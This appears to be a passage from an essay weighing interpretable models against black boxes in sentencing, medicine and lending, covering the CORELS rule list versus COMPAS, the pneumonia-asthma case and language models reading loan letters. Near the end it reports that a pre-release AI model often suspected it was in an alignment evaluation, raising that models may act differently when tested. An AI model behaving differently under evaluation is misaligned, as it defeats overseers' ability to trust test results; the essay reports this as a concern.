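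Rudin's other main premise is that readable models are usually as accurate as black boxes, or nearly so. This applies to structured data, meaning tables in which each column has a clear meaning, such as income or number of late payments. When such data is well prepared, a logistic regression often does about as well as a neural network. When Rudin and colleagues predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms they tried differed by at most 1% in performance. They gained more by reading the models to find and correct mistakes in the data. In a 2018 FICO competition, entrants had to build a black box that predicted credit defaults and then explain it. Readable models did just as well on FICO's data, and one that Rudin helped to build won a prize.

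A limited set of records rarely singles out one best model. Many models with quite different structures may be almost equally accurate, and the larger and more varied this group is, the more likely it is to include a simple one. An accurate simple model is therefore likely but not guaranteed, and finding one can take a lot of computing and expert work. Rudin thinks the work is worthwhile when a flawed model could keep someone in prison for years.

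Rudin has not yet found a high-stakes problem that requires a complete black box, and suggests two possible laws. The stricter one would ban black-box models for certain decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. The milder one would require organisations that introduce black-box models to report how accurate interpretable models are at the same task.

### Three rules beside COMPAS

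Rudin's main example is a short list of rules that predicts whether a defendant will face a new charge within two years:

1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 or 22 and has two or three previous offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three previous offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

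*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), which Rudin co-wrote, describes how an algorithm called CORELS found this list in records from Broward County, Florida. (Rudin's own article prints the age band in the second rule as 21 to 23.) CORELS looks for the list that minimises

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ set to 0.005, as it was here, an extra rule has to lower the error rate by at least half a percentage point to be worth adding. CORELS shortens the search by working out how good any list with a given beginning could be, and discarding all of those lists at once if none could beat the best list so far. When the search ends, no other list made from the same building blocks is better by this measure.

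| | Rule list | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Age, sex, number of previous offences | Over 130 |
| Open to inspection | Yes | No, it is a trade secret |
| Average accuracy on ten test sets | 66.5% | 66.0% |

The half-point difference is much smaller than the variation from one test set to another, so the two are about equally accurate. Neither is very accurate. Of the 6,907 people in the records, 46% faced a new charge, so predicting "no new charge" for everybody would have been right 54% of the time.

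Dressel and Farid (2018) reached a similar result with a different method in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*. A simple formula with two inputs predicted recidivism nearly as well as COMPAS, which uses 137, and so did people with little or no experience of criminal justice.

This is strong evidence that the courts gain nothing from the secrecy of COMPAS. It is weaker evidence that simple models can match complex ones, because COMPAS may not be very complex. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks people could understand it if its owner published it. The records may also contain so little information about who will reoffend that all methods quickly reach the same limit on accuracy. A chest scan contains much more information, which gives a complex model more room to outperform a simple one.

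The short list has practical advantages even at equal accuracy. If court staff enter 1% of answers incorrectly, about 73% of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one error, compared with about 3% of forms with three answers. A judge can also see that the list leaves out how serious the current charge is. COMPAS leaves it out too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

The list isn't necessarily fair. Like COMPAS, it wrongly predicts a new charge for Black defendants more often than for white ones. CORELS's best lists never used race, even when the researchers included it as an input. But Black defendants in the county were on average younger than white defendants and had more previous crimes (4.4 against 2.6). Anyone who reads the list can see where the disparity comes from and argue about whether previous offences should count so heavily.

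### London's case for tested accuracy

*The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) sets out and replies to London's argument that, if medicine accepts treatments because they work, it has no reason to reject a diagnostic model only because nobody can explain it. London points to aspirin, which doctors prescribed for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and to lithium, which they have used to stabilise patients' moods for half a century although it is still uncertain why it works.

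London adds that treatments based on plausible explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons used to remove far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer, on the theory that this would make the cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually proved the theory false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which researchers hoped would protect them. They developed more cancer than people who did not take the doses, and more of them died.

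London concludes that test results deserve more weight than explanations in fields like medicine, where knowledge of causes is patchy. Suppose a black box detects 94% of cancers and an interpretable model detects 91%. A hospital that chooses the interpretable model will miss 300 more cancers in every 10,000. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is evidence of a benefit that makes up for the lost accuracy.

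Under London's standard, regulators would approve a model only for particular tasks, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. Developers would have to test it on data from several places, run trials that measure patients' health, and keep checking it after hospitals start to use it.

| | For readable models | For tested accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc explanations | They are wrong somewhere, and users can't tell where | Plausible explanations have led doctors to harm patients |
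| Price of a readable model | Little or no accuracy, on structured data | Often some accuracy, which patients pay for |
| Grounds for relying on a model | People can see what it computes | Trials show that it works for this task |
| What to use | A readable model, unless a black box is clearly better | The most accurate model, for tested tasks only |

The two sides agree more than their conclusions suggest. Neither would trust a black box just because it came with a convincing explanation, and London's argument gives no reason to prefer a black box when a readable model is equally accurate. They disagree about whether to use a black box when it is more accurate, and about how often that happens.

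### Pursuing the aims directly

In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan questions whether the choice between opaque and interpretable models is so important. People who ask for an interpretable model usually want it as a means to something else, such as justifying a decision or checking that the model doesn't discriminate. They can often do this without understanding the model. For example, a lender can test for racial discrimination with matched pairs of files.

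Understanding the model may not give people what they want. Krishnan compares reporting how a neural network reached its output to a person being asked for their reasons and describing how their neurons are firing. The description could be true and still leave open whether the answer was good.

This is right about aims that someone can state in advance, since a lender worried about racial bias can test for it. But the lender can't design a test for a problem no one has thought of, and the best-known argument for readable models comes from such a problem.

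### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large health-care project from the mid-1990s in which researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the rest at home. The researchers compared models by their AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. On one set of records, a neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77, where guessing would score 0.5.

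Another program in the project was less accurate than the neural network, but it learned rules that people could read. One surprising rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalls showing the project's doctors the rule that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The doctors considered asthma a serious danger for pneumonia patients, but thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma notice trouble with their breathing early and go to a doctor sooner. The hospitals then often sent them straight to intensive care, which worked so well that fewer of them died.

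A model that had learned that asthmatic patients die less often than others might have recommended sending them home. Suppose 5% of asthmatic patients die when treated in intensive care, 25% would die at home, and 10% of other patients die. The model correctly predicts a 5% death rate for the asthmatic patients in the records and rates them as low-risk. If doctors then send 1,000 new asthmatic patients home, 250 die instead of 50. Testing the model on past patients would not have revealed the danger, because the asthmatic patients among them had received intensive care.

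The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected that, for instance by retraining it without the asthmatic patients, but they worried about what else it might have learned. If pregnant women had also received extra care, the network might recommend sending them home too. The researchers chose logistic regression instead, although it was less accurate, because they could correct the asthma problem by changing one weight.

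Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's data sets, with 14,199 patients and 46 inputs. They used a more flexible kind of readable model, which adds up a separate curve for each input and a few grids for pairs of inputs:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each fⱼ is a curve that doctors can view on a graph, such as risk plotted against age. The model's AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for the better of two black-box methods. The comparison didn't include a neural network, but Caruana reports that the model is as accurate as the best neural networks from the 1990s.

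The asthma pattern appeared again. In the curves, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, probably for similar reasons. Nobody had noticed this in the original project. Doctors could set such a curve to zero or redraw it. Caruana warns that simply deleting asthma from the data before training wouldn't solve the problem, presumably because other inputs, such as wheezing, carry some of the same information.

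Defenders of readable models conclude that people have to see what a model has learned before they let it affect patients. London draws nearly the opposite conclusion. London argues that the model's prediction was correct, because asthmatics who get the usual care are less likely to die, but that it would have been a mistake to use that prediction to decide who gets the care. The same problem affects every patient in the records, since all the outcomes depended partly on treatment. London also fears that a readable model encourages people to mistake its associations for causes, and recommends working out which question the data can answer and testing the model for that use only.

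Caruana accepts much of this. An insurer deciding how much money to set aside for patients' future care should let asthma lower the predicted risk of death, because in practice it does. Whether the model is correct depends on what people use it for.

London has identified the source of the error, and reading the model doesn't remove it. Doctors correct only the curves that look wrong to them. If extra care made a high risk look moderate, the curve might seem sensible and nobody would correct it. But London's remedy depends on someone realising that the records don't measure what the hospital needs to know. In this project, people realised this because they read a strange rule. A clinical trial might also have uncovered the problem, but by harming asthmatic patients whom the model sent home.

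### From the test to the clinic

Even for a single well-defined task, a more accurate model doesn't always lead to better decisions, because doctors have to combine its advice with their own judgement and may ignore the advice. Hatherley and colleagues cite research on algorithm aversion, in which people keep rejecting an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well. Such rejection is more common among experts and when users find the algorithm opaque.

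Invented figures show how this could reverse London's conclusion. Suppose doctors alone are right 80% of the time. A black box is right 92% of the time, but doctors follow it in only 60% of cases. A readable model is right 89% of the time, and doctors follow it in 95% of cases. If the cases in which doctors follow the model are random, they will be right about 87% of the time with the black box and 89% with the readable model. Hatherley and colleagues therefore apply London's phrase to the opposite view, arguing that a blanket preference for accuracy may itself be lethal.

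Doctors may also want something other than the most accurate verdict. In one study, some pathologists only wanted the system to point out suspicious areas for them to examine themselves. One said that "it doesn't have to be very accurate". A pathologist who works this way needs to know what the system flagged as suspicious.

These objections are stronger against people who rely on a model's test score than against London, who asks for trials that measure patients' health. Such a trial would show if doctors were ignoring the black box. The assumption that doctors will make better use of a readable model also needs testing. In the experiment with New York flats, people who could see a simple formula did not follow it more closely than people who could not, and they were worse at catching its large mistakes.

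Grote has a more serious objection to the comparison with drugs. If a trial includes the relevant groups of patients, doctors can often expect a drug to have a similar effect elsewhere. A model can fail in another hospital in the same city because the staff label their data differently or use another camera. One model for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during development, but when a hospital in Thailand used it, poor lighting produced many images it couldn't grade. A good trial result therefore supports using a model in places similar to the trial sites, and somebody has to check which differences matter.

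Grote prefers models with some built-in interpretability for this reason, but doubts that Rudin's simplest models can replace neural networks for medical images. A decision tree over pixels would be neither accurate nor readable. Rudin suggests neural networks that compare parts of an image with typical examples, such as the head of a particular species of bird. A team that included Rudin built one for breast scans. Its AUC was about seven points below the radiologists' 0.91, and Grote notes that it is unclear how the model compares with an unrestricted network. So we don't yet know how much accuracy would be lost by using a readable model for medical images.

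### Decisions that accuracy doesn't settle

London's argument about medicine is harder to apply to loans. A doctor and a patient normally both want the patient to get better, whereas a lender wants to avoid defaults and an applicant wants the money. The lender may be satisfied with a model that is right 90% of the time, but an applicant it wrongly refuses gets no benefit from its accuracy on others. The public may see this difference too. Hatherley and colleagues mention a study with citizens' juries in which people were less inclined to put interpretability above accuracy in health care than in other areas.

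A lender can't fully measure its model's accuracy, because it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. To run an experiment comparable to a drug trial, it would have to approve a random sample of the applicants its model would refuse, and accept the losses. Without such an experiment, test results provide the least information about refused applicants, who have the most reason to complain.

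The lender may owe those people reasons even if its model is very accurate, as Beisbart and Räz suggested, and in many places the law requires them. The model's past accuracy isn't a reason for refusing a particular person, and it gives the applicant with the hospital stay nothing to check or dispute. The rule list for defendants does give such reasons, although a 19-year-old man with a clean record might well find his age and sex unacceptable as reasons.

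Critics reply that this holds machines to a higher standard than people. Hatherley and colleagues quote John Zerilli and colleagues, who wrote in 2019 that people are "frequently mistaken about their real (internal) motivations" and often hide this with reasons they invent afterwards. If society lets loan officers and judges make decisions even though nobody can inspect their brains, forbidding a model because it is opaque seems inconsistent.

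Grote reports an argument by Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh that when a technical system goes wrong, the cause is often a poor choice by its designers. Someone must be able to examine the technical details to find and correct that choice. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a human loan officer, whose brain nobody designed or can redesign.

The charge of a double standard is a good argument against banning all opaque models, but it doesn't affect Rudin's main claim, which compares one machine with another. If a list of three rules performs as well as a secret formula, the fact that judges are opaque too is no reason to choose the formula. Treating people and machines alike could also mean asking more of people. A lender could give its officers and its model the same files and compare their errors. Dressel and Farid made a similar comparison and found that untrained people were as accurate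 as the machine, which undermines the usual reason for buying one.

### Language models that fill in a form

Rudin's argument applies fully to language models when they assess the income, debts and late payments in a loan file, because these are structured data and the FICO competition was about credit risk. A lender that uses a language model to weigh these figures should be able to show that the model does better than a formula with three inputs. Rudin's milder proposal would require the lender to publish the comparison.

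A formula can't take the covering letter as input, but the lender could use a language model to fill in a form from the letter and a simple model to make the decision from the form. Su Merchants Bank already uses a large model for the first step.

Turning text into inputs for simple models is an older idea than language models. In the New York project, Rudin and colleagues did this with repair workers' free-text notes, and the simple models were the most accurate they found. In a second study, Caruana and colleagues predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 inputs that included summaries of doctors' notes. Their readable model had an AUC of 0.7833, almost identical to the best black box's 0.7835. It had over 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to take in, but a doctor could look at the few that mattered most for one patient, much as an applicant can follow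 a single path through a very large decision tree.

Suppose the lender uses the scorecard that gave the applicant 23 points when 30 were needed, and adds a rule that late payments during a hospital stay don't count. The form has the question "Did the late payments fall during a stay in hospital?" If the language model answers yes, the score rises to 43 and the applicant gets the loan. If it misses the sentence about the hospital, the score stays at 23. (A lender in the EU would first have to settle whether the ban on using health data allows such a question.)

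The decision rule is now completely transparent, but the answer on the form still comes from a black box. The language model might misread a letter, or rate the same story as more credible when the writer's spelling is good. Small error rates also add up, as they do with COMPAS forms. If the model fills in ten answers and gets each one right 98% of the time, independently of the others, about 18% of forms will contain at least one mistake.

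These mistakes are much easier to find than a mistaken refusal. A letter either mentions a hospital stay or it doesn't, so the lender can have staff read 500 letters and compare their answers with the model's. The lender can also withhold the postcode from the model at this stage. It can send the completed form to the applicant, who knows the facts and can correct errors before the scorecard produces a decision. Wrong data is among the strongest grounds for contesting a refusal, and sending the form lets the applicant see the data.

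This works only if the questions are about facts. If the language model has to rate "how reliable the applicant seems" from 1 to 10, the opaque judgement has only moved from the verdict to the form, and the scorecard has a line that nobody can interpret, like "bureau factor 17".

The form also leaves out anything its questions don't cover. An applicant may write that they paid late because their employer paid them late. If the form has no question about wages, this explanation won't affect the score, whereas a language model that decided the whole case might have taken it into account. The lender could add a box for other circumstances and send every file with an entry to a loan officer. A person would then decide the unusual cases, which a fixed list of questions handles worst.

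### What a test of a language model establishes

If the lender lets the language model decide the whole case, it has to rely on something like London's standard. Suppose the lender tests the model on 1,000 past loans and its verdicts match the outcomes in 90% of them. The margin of error is about two percentage points either way, but this accounts only for chance in which loans the lender picked.

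The 90% accuracy applies to one prompt, one version of the model and one temperature setting. Small changes to a prompt can matter, as the Hong Kong banks found, so a lender could test 20 wordings of the prompt and report the worst result along with the average. If accuracy ranges from 78% to 91%, the lender should not expect 90% after someone edits the prompt. The developer of a rented language model may also update it without telling the lender, whereas a drug company can't change a pill between the trial and the pharmacy. The approval would have to lapse whenever the model or the prompt changes.

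The lender can keep its own wording constant, but it can't control how applicants write. It could reword each test letter in several ways without changing the facts, and count how often the verdict changes. If the verdict changes for one file in five, the result for those applicants depends on style or luck, however well the model does on average. The letters will also change over time. Next year's applicants may ask a language model to write theirs, and a test on letters that people wrote themselves would be weak evidence of how the lender's model will treat those applicants.

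A model may also behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Some decisions cannot be tested for accuracy. Nothing that happens later will show whether a history of the plastics industry "relates to DEI", so DOGE could not have met London's standard with any amount of testing. Rudin's standard would have been more useful. The staff would have had to decide what they meant by DEI to write even three readable rules for choosing grants, and the scholars who lost their money could have seen the definition and disputed it.
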